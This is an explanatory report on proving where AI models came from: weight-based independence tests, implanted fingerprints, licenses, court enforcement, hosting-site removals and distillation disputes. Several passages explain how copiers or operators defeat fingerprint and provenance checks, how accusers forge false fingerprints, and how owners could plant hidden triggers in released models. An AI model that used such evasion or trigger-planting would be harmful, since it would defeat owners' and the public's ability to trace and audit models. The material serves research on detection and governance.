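| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 0% | 90% | 60–80% |

The 10% for the unmodified Llama 3 suggests that the implanting failed, so that row is weak evidence about fine-tuning. On the other two models, iSeal survived fine-tuning fairly well. Merging the marked model with another reduced iSeal's success rate to zero on all three. The testers had a competing method to promote and may not have set iSeal up as well as its inventors would have, but an owner should not count on the reported 100%.

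### Were two models trained independently?

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models started from separate sets of random numbers. An investigator can use it to calculate how often unrelated models would look as similar by chance, which similarity scores alone don't show.

The test relies on the units in a model's hidden layers having no natural order. Shuffling them, along with their connections, leaves the model's answers unchanged. Ordinary training treats every position alike, so if the random starting values had been in a different order, training would have produced the same model with its units in that order. So if a second model is independent, its units should resemble the first model's units no more in their actual order than in any other.

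To test this, the researchers shuffle one model T times and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{t : s_t \ge s\}}{T+1}$$

where s is the similarity between the two real models, s_t is the similarity after the t-th shuffle, and # counts how many shuffles did at least as well as the real order. With 99 shuffles and none as similar as the real order, p is 0.01. For independent models, a result that low would occur only once in 100 tests.

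A faster version pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units tend to occupy the same positions. Each layer has thousands of units, so a strong pattern almost never arises by chance. Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the same design, which form 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The faster test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for these related pairs. One of the models was Llemma, whose further training amounted to more than a third of Llama 2's original training.

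The researchers also tested Miqu, the model that leaked from one of Mistral's business partners, and found that it was derived from Meta's Llama 2. The test shows only that two models are related, so determining which came first requires other evidence, such as release dates.

A copier can defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore made a second version for a common type of layer in which each unit has two sets of incoming weights. Shuffling has to move both sets together, so the test matches the two models' units once using each set and checks whether the two matchings agree. This version has no exact guarantee, but its results on 141 independent pairs were spread out as valid p-values should be, and its results for every related pair were close to zero. It still worked after the researchers replaced single layers with newly trained ones. It also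 works on models of different sizes, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

By this definition, a model trained from scratch on another model's answers is independent, even if it has learned the same harmful skills. Comparing weights cannot detect such imitations, but some implanted fingerprints do pass to them.

### Family trees and training records

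If a test can show that two models are related, repeating it over many pairs should produce a family tree. Casper and colleagues cite Horwitz and colleagues, who reconstructed such trees from weights alone. Charting a whole site like Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models may arrive in a day. Merged models are harder to trace because they have several parents and most existing methods look for only one. There is also no good way to measure how much each parent contributed.

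Developers could also document a model's origin themselves. In proof-of-learning, a developer saves intermediate versions of the model during training, together with the data used between them. A judge can then repeat parts of the training to check that each version leads to the next. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) identifies three problems with using this record to prove ownership. The record covers only the exact model that the developer trained, so a thief can evade it by making small changes to the model. A thief could also produce a valid record by using as much computing power as the developer did, and other researchers have shown how to forge one with less.

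Training records may be more useful for safety claims. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer could use cryptography to prove that its training data excluded a certain kind of harmful material, without revealing the data. Outsiders could then check for biology filtering like that tested by O'Brien and colleagues, instead of taking the developer's word for it. But producing such proofs for a large model currently takes far too much computation, and developers with something to hide would not volunteer them.

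### When the operator fights back

Most tests of fingerprints involve changes that ordinary users make, such as fine-tuning or compression. Nasery and colleagues instead considered an operator who has the weights, runs the service, and knows the fingerprinting method but not the owner's secrets. The operator also has to keep the model useful to paying customers.

They tested ten methods, most of which implant fingerprints, and measured the share of the owner's test queries that failed. Every query failed for eight methods: Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash, ImF, FPEdit, Perinucleus, MergePrint, RoFL and ProFLingo. For EditMF, 94% failed, and for a method that watermarks answers on one subject, 65% failed. The models remained nearly as good on ordinary tasks.

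Most of these methods depended on one exact, memorized answer or on queries that looked nothing like a normal user's. The study did not test comparisons of weights or representations, and it assumed that the thief controls the service. But a hosting site that downloads a suspect file can run the model itself, so an uploader can tamper with the weights but can't alter the answers after the model produces them.

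Methods published in 2026 mostly try to avoid the exact answers and strange queries. SimPrint, the method from Hong, Peng and colleagues, spreads an owner's signature over 192 ordinary questions with two acceptable answers each. It groups the answers into 24 symbols and adds enough redundancy to recover the signature if

$$2e + r \le 16$$

where e is the number of wrong symbols and r the number with a missing answer. Up to eight symbols can therefore be wrong if none are missing. In the inventors' tests, this worked every time after fine-tuning, merging, pruning, compression and changes to the wording of the questions.

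*The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a fingerprint based on how a model structures its concluding sentences on a subject such as medicine. The owner asks 100 ordinary questions and claims the model if at least 22 answers end with one of several secret sentence structures. The researchers estimate that an unmarked model would reach 22 less than once in 1,000 tests. They detected the fingerprint in all 57 combinations of models and conditions they tried, including some in which the operator rewrote the answers.

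Both methods address the weaknesses that Nasery and colleagues exposed, but the published results come from the methods' inventors. The older methods also looked strong until someone designed attacks specifically for them. An operator could learn to spot a sentence structure that appears in a fifth or more of a model's medical answers.

### False claims

The accuser can also be dishonest. A company could accuse an innocent competitor, or try to get the competitor's model removed from a hosting site. Publishing a commitment in advance stops an accuser from choosing triggers after examining the competitor's model, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues showed that it does not stop an accuser who plans ahead.

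One attack on fingerprinting uses the fact that different image classifiers often make the same mistakes. An accuser looks for slightly altered pictures that several models get wrong in the same way and registers them as a fingerprint. A model that a competitor later trains independently is likely to make the same mistakes, so the competitor appears to have stolen the accuser's model. *FIT-Print* (2025) points out that an early registration date makes such a claim look stronger.

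Making the pictures took 9 to 19 minutes, not counting the time to train a few models to practice on. The false claims succeeded against all six methods tested when the threshold for proof was moderate. The researchers also tried the pictures on Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, without any knowledge of how it worked. It gave the accuser's answers for 68% of them, above the highest threshold calculated for any method, 59%.

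The simplest remedy is for the judge to try the fingerprint on models known to be independent and reject it if they "match" too. The judge could also choose the test inputs, as the registration authority does in iSeal. For an implanted fingerprint, this means involving the authority before every release, but for an intrinsic one the judge can wait for a dispute. Training a model to resist altered pictures also helps, but it takes 3 to 30 times as long, and in one experiment it lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%.

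Registration is still necessary to rule out claims invented after the fact, so SimPrint requires owners to commit to their secret settings before release.

Comparing weights does not remove the problem either. According to Zhang, Xu and Zheng, HuRef's result depends partly on input tokens, and an accuser can choose tokens that make unrelated models look more alike. Their own method, SELF, uses no inputs. It calculates how strongly matrix products such as W_Q W_Kᵀ stretch space in different directions, and the disguises described above do not change these values.

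An accuser could exploit even a perfect test of descent by downloading an innocent developer's open model, fine-tuning it, and claiming that the original is the derivative. The test would correctly show that the two models are related, so the developer would need dated proof that they had the weights first.

### What public monitoring would need

An owner in a dispute usually has one suspect and can keep the test questions secret. Someone looking for dangerous models has to search whole sites, explain the results to people who may contest them, and cover models whose makers never cooperated. The table compares the methods on the last two requirements.

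| Method | Does the developer have to prepare before release? | Can outsiders repeat the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights or representations | No | Yes, if they have both models |
| Questions designed from the original's weights | No | Yes, but publishing the questions lets operators prepare for them |
| Implanted fingerprints | Yes | Only through someone trusted with the secret |
| Training records | Yes | Only if the developer shares them |

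Suppose researchers discover that a popular open model gives dangerous help with biology. A hosting site could then look for its derivatives by comparing weights, with or without the developer's consent. Comparing two million files with one model takes two million tests, while comparing all of them with each other would take about two trillion. The site could also start by skipping the many files whose layers have the wrong dimensions, although that would miss derivatives that someone had resized. The exact test has an advantage here because its p-values for related models are so small that false alarms would be negligible even across millions of files. But the site would miss uploads that contain only LoRA matrices unless it could tell which base model they belong to.

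Spotting re-uploads of a removed model is a different problem from testing descent. A site can recognize an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the file, but changing a single weight changes the hash. Fingerprints survive such changes, but they may also match different models built on the same base. A model for making nude pictures of a neighbor and a model for drawing cows may share a base, so a test of descent would find them related. In the REEF results, a chatbot and a mathematics model both scored above 0.99 against Llama 2. A site needs to compare what fine-tuning added, perhaps by subtracting the base model's weights from both files. For LoRA uploads, it would have to compare the product of the two small matrices, because a copier can disguise each matrix in the same way as W_Q and W_K.

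The tests of descent described here were also developed mainly for language models, while the documented re-uploads were image models. To check for re-uploads, a site needs some record of what it removed, but keeping a model made to generate child abuse images, or sending it to other sites, could be illegal as well as dangerous. A list of numbers like SELF's might let sites share a fingerprint without sharing the model.

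Testing every model on a site for dangerous abilities would take far more computing than comparing weights, especially if the testers also fine-tune each one to see what it can relearn. Casper and colleagues suggest using information about models' origins to decide which ones to test. Testers could examine a base model and a few of its derivatives, then concentrate on the families with the most worrying results. Mistakes matter less here than in decisions to remove models, because a false alarm leads to one unnecessary test rather than harm to an innocent developer.

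A model's descent probably predicts its knowledge better than it predicts which requests it will refuse. Thousands of models with their safeguards removed, for example, come from the same base models as others that still refuse harmful requests. A tester therefore can't assume that a derivative is safe because its parent was.

Sites that sell nude pictures of real people usually keep their AI models on their own servers, so an investigator can only send requests and examine the results. The operator also has a strong motive to interfere. Nasery and colleagues found fingerprints weakest under these conditions.

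## Acting on proof of origin: licenses, courts and hosting platforms

Suppose an investigator proves, despite the operator's interference, that a website selling nude pictures of real people runs a derivative of the company's image model. The website keeps selling pictures until somebody acts on the proof. After the match, four more steps have to succeed: the match has to lead to a person or business, someone needs a legal ground for acting against them, a court or hosting site has to grant a remedy, and the remedy has to affect copies that already exist. If each of the five steps, including the match, succeeds 70% of the time once the earlier ones have, all five succeed about 17% of the time.

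Proof of a model's origin can lead to enforcement against a business. Enforcement against an anonymous person usually fails at the point where someone needs a name, and a better fingerprint does not reveal who that person is.

### Licenses that forbid harmful uses

An owner who publishes weights can attach a license that lists forbidden uses. The best-known licenses of this kind are the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). Most of them let people use and modify a model for anything not on the list. The license of Stable Diffusion 2, for example, forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", so a man who uses it to make fake nude pictures of his neighbor is breaking the license.

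These licenses spread quickly. In September 2022, only 0.54% of model pages on Hugging Face had an OpenRAIL license, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). By January 2024, RAIL licenses were the second most common type on the site, and *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) found them most often on image generators, because Stable Diffusion had adopted one. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) later examined 1.7 million model pages. Almost 650,000 had a license, and of those, 12.1% had a RAIL license and 61.5% an open-source one. About 79,000 pages therefore had RAIL terms, less than 5% of the total.

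Page counts understate the reach of such terms, because several popular model families have them, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and DeepSeek. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licenses with use policies were replacing licenses without them, measured by downloads. But Alibaba's Qwen, Microsoft's Phi and the Mistral models mostly come with open-source licenses that forbid no particular use, so someone worried about a license's terms can pick one of those models instead.

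A developer can't safely get the same effect by adding a use policy to a standard open-source license. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that one such license, Apache 2.0, grants broad rights without conditions and doesn't allow limits on use, so it often overrides the policy.

### How the terms get lost

A license's restrictions reach the next user only if the person who shares a derivative passes them on. Gemma's license, which forbids making pornography, requires this. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that people often attach a different license to a derivative, sometimes replacing one that forbids commercial use with the MIT license, which allows almost anything. The researchers found an ordering of the licenses, roughly from commercial to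 permissive, that 84% of the changes followed. This figure doesn't measure how many derivatives lose their restrictions.

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) measured how often license conditions carried over from datasets to models and from models to software projects. Models trained on datasets that forbade commercial use had the same kind of license 20.7% of the time. For datasets whose license required people to share their work on the same terms, the figure was 3.9%. GitHub projects that used a model with a use-restricting license had that kind of license only 0.4% of the time.

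The last figure probably exaggerates the problem. A project's license may cover only its own code, and the model it loads may still be under its original terms. But a person who reads only the project's license will not learn that the model has restrictions. This is more likely when a model has been modified repeatedly, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes 7% of model downloads to models that have been through at least two rounds of modification.

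If a test of descent showed that an unlabeled model came from Gemma, a hosting site could display Gemma's terms on the model's page. That would inform a business that wants to comply, such as the farm supplier, but the harasser would ignore the terms.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

Even if the terms stay attached, a court may not enforce them. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that US copyright law probably does not protect model weights, which leaves the owner with little to license. (Peter Henderson, a computer scientist, also led the work on self-destructing models. Mark Lemley is a law professor.)

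Their argument starts with authorship. The US Copyright Office requires a human to have had creative control over a work and to have actually formed its expression. A developer chooses the training data and method, but an automatic procedure sets the model's billions of weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and the weights are essentially a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

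A developer might instead claim the weights as a compilation of the training data. But the United States has no separate database right, and it protects a compilation only if someone chose the contents with enough creativity. Collecting everything available on the internet does not qualify. More selective filtering might, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that it would give the developer rights in a model trained on the filtered data.

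One counterargument is that downloading a model is like copying a conventional program's object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Both copy the file literally, and copying object code infringes copyright even though people cannot read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while nobody wrote the weights. They acknowledge that developers can now edit some behaviors precisely, but most of what a model does still comes from automatic training.

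A judge could accept a watermark, fingerprint or any other ownership verification method as proof that a copier's file came from the company, and still find that the company has no right to enforce.

A contract does not depend on copyright, but Henderson and Lemley point out that terms of use bind at most the people who deal with the company. If the harasser downloads a renamed derivative from a stranger's account, he may never have agreed to them. Some US courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying material that copyright does not protect. Henderson and Lemley expect little help from federal laws against breaking digital locks and breaking into computers.

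When they wrote, no model developer had gone to court to enforce such terms, although companies had suspended some accounts. The argument is therefore a prediction about how courts would rule. Other scholars have raised similar doubts about Canadian and EU law. A developer could still win, especially against a business that downloaded the model from the official page and accepted the license there. But nobody should rely on a license as a safeguard until a court has upheld one.

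### Laws about the harmful act

Henderson and Lemley would prefer statutes that distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones. They see some benefit in weak licenses, because companies also use license terms to restrict competitors and researchers.

Public authorities can sue over some kinds of misuse without owning the model or proving which model was used. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that sell fake nude pictures made with modified open models. The city attorney sued under California's law against unfair business practices, seeking court orders and civil penalties. Prosecutors have also brought criminal cases against people who used AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

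California law also sets some license terms. Its AI Transparency Act requires certain developers to put a hidden, detectable label in the content their systems generate. A developer that licenses its system must require licensees by contract to preserve the labeling. If the developer learns that a licensee has disabled it, the developer must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system.

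Proof of origin could be useful under this law. Suppose a company finds an image model online that adds no label, and a fingerprint shows it was derived from the company's model. The company then knows someone removed the labeling and can revoke that person's license. This works when the licensee is a business with a signed contract. In an open release, the company may not know who modified the model, and revoking a license does not delete any copies.

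### Disputes over where a model came from

Public disputes over whether one model derives from another have so far depended on fairly ordinary evidence. In 2024, a team released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* describes it as a derivative of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, released without proper credit. After people discussed the resemblance publicly, including on MiniCPM's GitHub page, the team acknowledged the violation and withdrew the model. Public criticism was enough because the team's members had released the model under their own names and had reputations to lose.

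In the Miqu leak, also in 2024, the only evidence was the statement by Mistral's chief executive. Mistral knew which business partner the leak came from, but people who downloaded the model from Hugging Face had made no agreement with Mistral. Miqu was derived from Llama 2, so Meta's use policy for Llama 2 might also apply to it, which complicates ownership.

In January 2025, people noticed that DeepSeek R1's answers resembled those of OpenAI's o1, and accusations of "IP theft" followed. Melissa Holyoak, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, said that DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on AI outputs in violation of OpenAI's policies. Similar answers alone are weak evidence of such training, because two models can learn the same style from the same public text.

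Account records are better evidence of imitation than model weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that federal investigators found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect outputs from leading American models. Comparing weights would not have shown this. The legal basis for a claim is also uncertain. According to Henderson and Lemley, AI companies generally do not own their models' outputs, so they would have to rely on the terms that the account holders accepted.

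### Removal by a hosting site

A hosting site can act without a court and without knowing an uploader's real name. The owner's contract claim may not cover an uploader who never agreed to the model's license, but anyone who uploads a file has to accept the site's rules.

Hugging Face has used a model's origin as a reason to remove it. In 2022 and 2023, it took down models related to China's leader, Xi Jinping. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* describes one of them, a fine-tuned model of Xi singing. Staff decided that people were clearly using it for political purposes, which violated a special clause in the license of a project it was built on. To apply that clause, the site had to know what the model was built on.

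The case also shows how such power can restrict political speech. Hugging Face at first hid the details of the removal request. After journalists reported on a draft of the study, it restored some of those details and said the rightsholder had made the request. If sites start removing models on the basis of fingerprints, uploaders will need to know who complained and what the test found to contest a mistake.

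Removing a model from one site does not affect copies elsewhere. After Civitai banned models of real people, users re-uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face. A wider ban would require other sites to adopt the same rule and recognize the same files, including slightly altered ones.

Removal can still make harmful models harder to find, which matters most for people with little technical skill. Casper and colleagues note that withdrawing a model can make it much harder to get, even though existing copies remain in use. Removal may work best against the accounts that repackage models for less skilled users. Closing the three most productive accounts in 10a Labs' count and deleting their files would remove from Hugging Face about 4,200 compressed text models that lack safeguards. The owners could open new accounts, but they would have to upload the files again and rebuild their audience.

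### Barring Chinese models from federal work

On November 20, 2026, two committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), they recommend barring such models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want a standard for where companies get their models and an AI "bill of materials" listing a product's components.

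A narrower ban is already in force. In October, the Department of Homeland Security disclosed a July order to remove DeepSeek from federal civilian computer systems. The order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek, but private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (The Korea Times, 2026). *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes tracking those third-party products as a major challenge.

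The House report explains that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. If a federal contractor bought customer-service software whose supplier had used a renamed derivative of Qwen, the bill of materials would contain only what the supplier declared. The supplier might be lying, or might have taken the model from a page that did not name its base model. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports Cisco research that found country-of-origin labels can obscure the earlier models on which a model depends. To catch a false or mistaken declaration, the government would need to test the model itself.

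Tests of descent would be comparatively easy to apply here. The government could require suppliers to hand over the weights for inspection as a condition of the contract. If it kept a list of 50 Chinese base models, each product would need only 50 comparisons. Suppliers also have a reputation and revenue to lose, so the condition for deterrence can hold even if the government tests only some products. Testing is harder if the supplier rents a model on someone else's server and cannot provide the weights.

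The rule would also need to define a Chinese model. An American company might fine-tune Qwen so heavily that most of the product's value comes from the company's own work, but a comparison of weights would still show the connection. It would not show one if the company had instead trained a new model from scratch on Qwen's answers. Merged models may be partly Chinese. A test can measure some of these relationships, but Congress or an agency has to decide which ones make a model Chinese.

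Knowing a model's origin is also a poor substitute for testing what it can do. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that a new open model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattacks on its own, and that removing its safeguards takes only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Banning federal contractors from using the model would make agencies safer from its hidden flaws, but it would not stop hackers from using the model to attack those agencies.

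### When the misuser is anonymous

The man with twenty photographs of his neighbor keeps his model on his own computer, so an investigator has no model to test. A watermark in his pictures would not identify him. The police would have to find him through the account that sent a picture or through someone who recognized the photographs.

Once they have his name, the legal claim against him no longer depends on the model. It concerns what he did to his neighbor, and he would be just as responsible if he had used an unmarked model or ordinary photo-editing software. A court may be able to make him delete his files, which would help her, but that would not remove the base model, or a shared version that someone else had already adapted to make nude pictures, from other people's computers.

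The same gap appears in more serious crimes. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Knowing the model may help defenders prepare for similar attacks, but it does little to narrow the list of suspects when anyone can download the weights.

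Hosting sites are the main exception, because they can remove a harmful model even if its uploader is anonymous. Removal works best before many people have downloaded the model, and against people who could not find or make another.

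## Where owners and the public want different things

When a hosting site removes a stolen model that people use to make nude pictures, it helps the model's owner and the women in the pictures. Protecting ownership and preventing misuse both require some control over a model after its release. But the owner usually holds that control, and may use it in ways that leave the public worse off.

### The case for shared interests

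Lixu Wang and colleagues made an early version of the argument in *Non-Transferable Learning*. They wrote that applicability authorization "goes far beyond IP protection" because it can control how people use models in general. In their example, a company such as Meta trains a recommendation system on data from adults and uses the method to keep the system from working for teenagers.

Owners also have a commercial reason to worry about misuse. Wang and colleagues, who developed Private Mask Pre-Training, point out that people may still associate a harmful derivative with the original model, which could damage the developer's reputation and lead to legal trouble. A developer can either keep its model private and sell access, or publish the weights and lose control of them. Some control after release might persuade more developers to publish. Five of the six researchers also helped organize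 the Lock-LLM workshop at NeurIPS, which treated ownership and misuse as one problem.

In simplified form, a company publishes its weights if

$$B > V + H$$

where B is what it gains from publishing, such as goodwill and outside improvements, V is the revenue it loses to copiers, and H is what harmful uses cost the company. Suppose B is $50 million, V is $40 million and H is $20 million. The company keeps the model private. If a new protection halves V, the right-hand side falls to $40 million and the company publishes, so researchers and small businesses get a model they would otherwise not have had.

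Owners could also pay for research that nobody else is funding. Casper and colleagues observe that private companies currently have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open models. They also expect good safeguards to help preserve the benefits of open models by preventing a backlash.

It is hard to tell how many companies keep their weights private because they lack such protection. Casper and colleagues found no mention of tamper-resistant training in the documentation of any popular open model they examined, so the developers of those models were apparently willing to publish without it. Companies that kept their weights private may have had other reasons.

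The inequality also shows that better protection for owners can lead to more misuse. H includes the harm misuse does to the company but not the harm it does to the victims. If a protection stops resellers but not harassers, V falls, the company publishes, and the harassers get a better model.

### Blocking all fine-tuning

An owner who wants to be paid for every adaptation would like to prevent all unauthorized fine-tuning. But people also fine-tune models to repair them. Suppose users discover that an open chatbot gives dangerous advice to people with eating disorders, and its developer has gone out of business. A charity could train the model to answer better, but only if fine-tuning still works. A clinic with an unusual scanner might also need to adapt a model, as might speakers of a language that the developer ignored. Safety researchers need to fine-tune models too, partly to find out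 how easily other people could make them harmful.

None of the nine tests in Wang and colleagues' experiments involved a harmful task, so the results are better evidence of what legitimate users would lose than of what the public would gain.

An owner could give trusted users the mask and let them fine-tune the model as they liked. The charity would then need the owner's permission to repair the model, and the owner might refuse a competitor or a researcher who wanted to publish the model's flaws. Blocking only harmful tasks, as SOPHON tries to do, would suit the public better. But it would leave a commercial copier free to adapt the model, so an owner has less reason to pay for this kind of protection.

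Customers may limit how much owners restrict fine-tuning. The House Homeland Security Committee and a second House committee examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that American companies adopt Chinese open models partly because those models can be customized. An American developer that blocked fine-tuning would probably lose such customers to models that anyone can modify for any purpose.

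### Who answers for a harmful derivative

If derivatives can be traced to a company's model, the company may earn license fees from profitable ones, but someone may also find it easier to sue the company over harmful ones. Suppose tracing would bring in $5 million in fees but create a 10% chance of a $100 million judgment. The expected loss of $10 million exceeds the fees, so the company would do better if nobody could trace its models.

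How realistic this is depends on who is responsible for a modified model. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties such as documentation on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach that threshold (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*).

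Two models from the fingerprinting tests show how high the threshold is. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, then trained it on 500 billion more, a quarter of the original amount, to make Code Llama. Other researchers trained Code Llama on roughly another 200 billion to make Llemma. Together these additions exceed a third of Llama 2's training, but neither does alone. A model can therefore change a great deal as it passes through several owners without any of them becoming a provider under this test.

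A separate EU directive covers compensation for harm from defective products. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, according to the legal blog Product Law Perspective (2026). The law firm Goodwin writes in *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) that the directive treats AI developers as manufacturers, along with anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. Several businesses can be liable for the same damage. But the original manufacturer may escape liability if the defect appeared after release and outside its control, according to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*.

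A business that turned a safe chatbot into a dangerous one and sold it would be a more likely defendant than the original developer. Manufacturers can also be liable for failing to provide updates that are within their control. It is unclear how courts will apply this to open-weight developers, who can publish a corrected version but cannot install it on other people's computers.

The directive is poorly suited to the case of the man who makes fake pictures of his neighbor, because his model worked as he intended and may not count as defective. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so it may not cover a hobbyist who gave away the derivative model the man used. Goodwin adds that distributors and the online platforms that sell a product may be liable in certain circumstances if victims cannot identify any responsible business in the EU.

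In the United States, state law mostly governs this question. Manufacturers traditionally have a defense if someone else substantially modified the product, but in many states that defense fails if the manufacturer could have foreseen the modification. Developers of open models can easily foresee that people will remove safeguards, since thousands of models with their safeguards removed are already online. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. Courts still have to divide the blame among them.

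Tracing could also help a developer in court. The developer could compare the derivative with the original to show that somebody removed a safeguard after release. A developer cannot easily prevent tracing, because outsiders can compare two open models' weights without its help. But it can decline to add a watermark or assist investigators, and fear of liability gives it a reason to do so.

### Secret keys and public tests

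Owners have good reason to keep keys, masks and trigger images secret, because a copier who knows them can use or remove them. But the public needs more than an owner's word that a model is safe, because outside testers have broken defenses against fine-tuning much sooner than the developers' own results suggested.

Security researchers typically reconcile these aims by assuming that an attacker knows everything about a defense except its secret credentials, as He and colleagues explain in the Locket paper. A developer can follow this principle by publishing its method and keeping only the key private. Outsiders can then, without the key, fine-tune the released weights to measure how long the protection lasts and compare weights to test whether one model was derived from another.

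The conflict remains for implanted watermarks and fingerprints, which outsiders cannot check without the owner's secrets. It also remains when developers obstruct tests that are technically possible, which protects them from embarrassment as much as from copying. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety testers, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

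Publishing every test would not be ideal for the public either, because some tests need to stay secret even from developers. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests for tampering, developers may add superficial safeguards that only look good in evaluations. Knowing the exact questions makes this even easier.

### Selling a capability

Locket, by He and colleagues, takes its idea from mobile games, which give away a basic version and charge for extras. The lock does not determine who should be authorized. The paper suggests payment or coupons, but a company could instead require a biosafety certificate, as in Wybitul's proposal, and the same adapters would make the model refuse users without one. The paper distinguishes locking dangerous features from locking premium ones, and places its own method in the second group.

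The two rules would produce different customers and different revenue. Suppose a company could sell a security-testing feature to 100,000 people for $20 a month, but only 5,000 of them would pass a background check. Requiring the check would cost the company $1.9 million a month in lost sales. Many of the rejected customers would have been harmless, so the company can reasonably argue that the check excludes too many people. But it can't tell from its sales figures which of the others wanted to break into a hospital's network.

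Price also excludes the wrong people. A criminal who expects to make $50,000 from an attack will pay $20, but a student or a small charity may not be able to.

One argument for pricing is that payment leaves a record. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists shared payment methods among the signs that accounts were working together. But records help only if the names behind them are real, and one reseller network that Anthropic found was running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. For a dangerous capability, a company would need to check identity and purpose as well as payment, but it has a financial reason to keep those checks light.

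### When the owner is the danger

All these techniques let the owner decide what a model should refuse or fail to do. *Non-Transferable Learning* acknowledges in its ethics statement that a malicious trainer could use the method to plant hidden triggers in a public model. The paper's watermark, which makes a model fail on pictures with a faint patch, would need little change to become such a trigger. An owner could use the patch to prove ownership in court, but could also use the same technique to make and sell security cameras that fail to recognize anyone wearing a certain pattern. A buyer who tested the cameras on ordinary pictures would not discover this flaw.

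American politicians already take this possibility seriously when the owner is foreign. The House committees warn that Chinese models can behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The same reasoning applies to owners of any nationality who have something to gain.

An owner can also forbid things that the public needs. According to Anthropic, accounts linked to DeepSeek asked Claude to write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to avoid these subjects. People who download a censored open model can fine-tune it to answer frankly. If the developer had made the censorship resistant to fine-tuning, users would lose that remedy, and the developer could describe the method as a safety measure.

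Switching models only helps users who know that something is wrong, and a good trigger is hard to find even with the weights. This limits the usual defense of owners, which is that users can choose another model and that owners who publish weights give up more power than they keep. Casper and colleagues similarly note that some models could concentrate a great deal of power if their developers kept them closed.

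### The distillation disputes

Since 2025, American developers have accused Chinese competitors of unauthorized distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs without permission. In 2024, according to the law and policy site Just Security, Microsoft researchers had already seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

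Three companies published accusations within 11 days in February 2026, according to Bouchard, an AI blogger. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was "free-riding" on American models. Google described a campaign that used 100,000 prompts to extract Gemini's reasoning. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of those exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

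Anthropic presents distillation of its models as a violation of its terms, a threat to public safety and a way around American export controls on chips. It argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards against using AI for biological weapons or cyberattacks, and that the danger grows if their developers publish the weights. In July it called for tighter export controls, as Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. The House committees combine the same concerns in the phrase "stolen intelligence".

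Supporters of new laws on distillation give different reasons for them. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, supports the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act because it would give American developers more time to make their models safe. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, quotes a sponsor of another bill who stresses how expensive it is for American companies to stay ahead. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US government had not put any company on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, over distillation.

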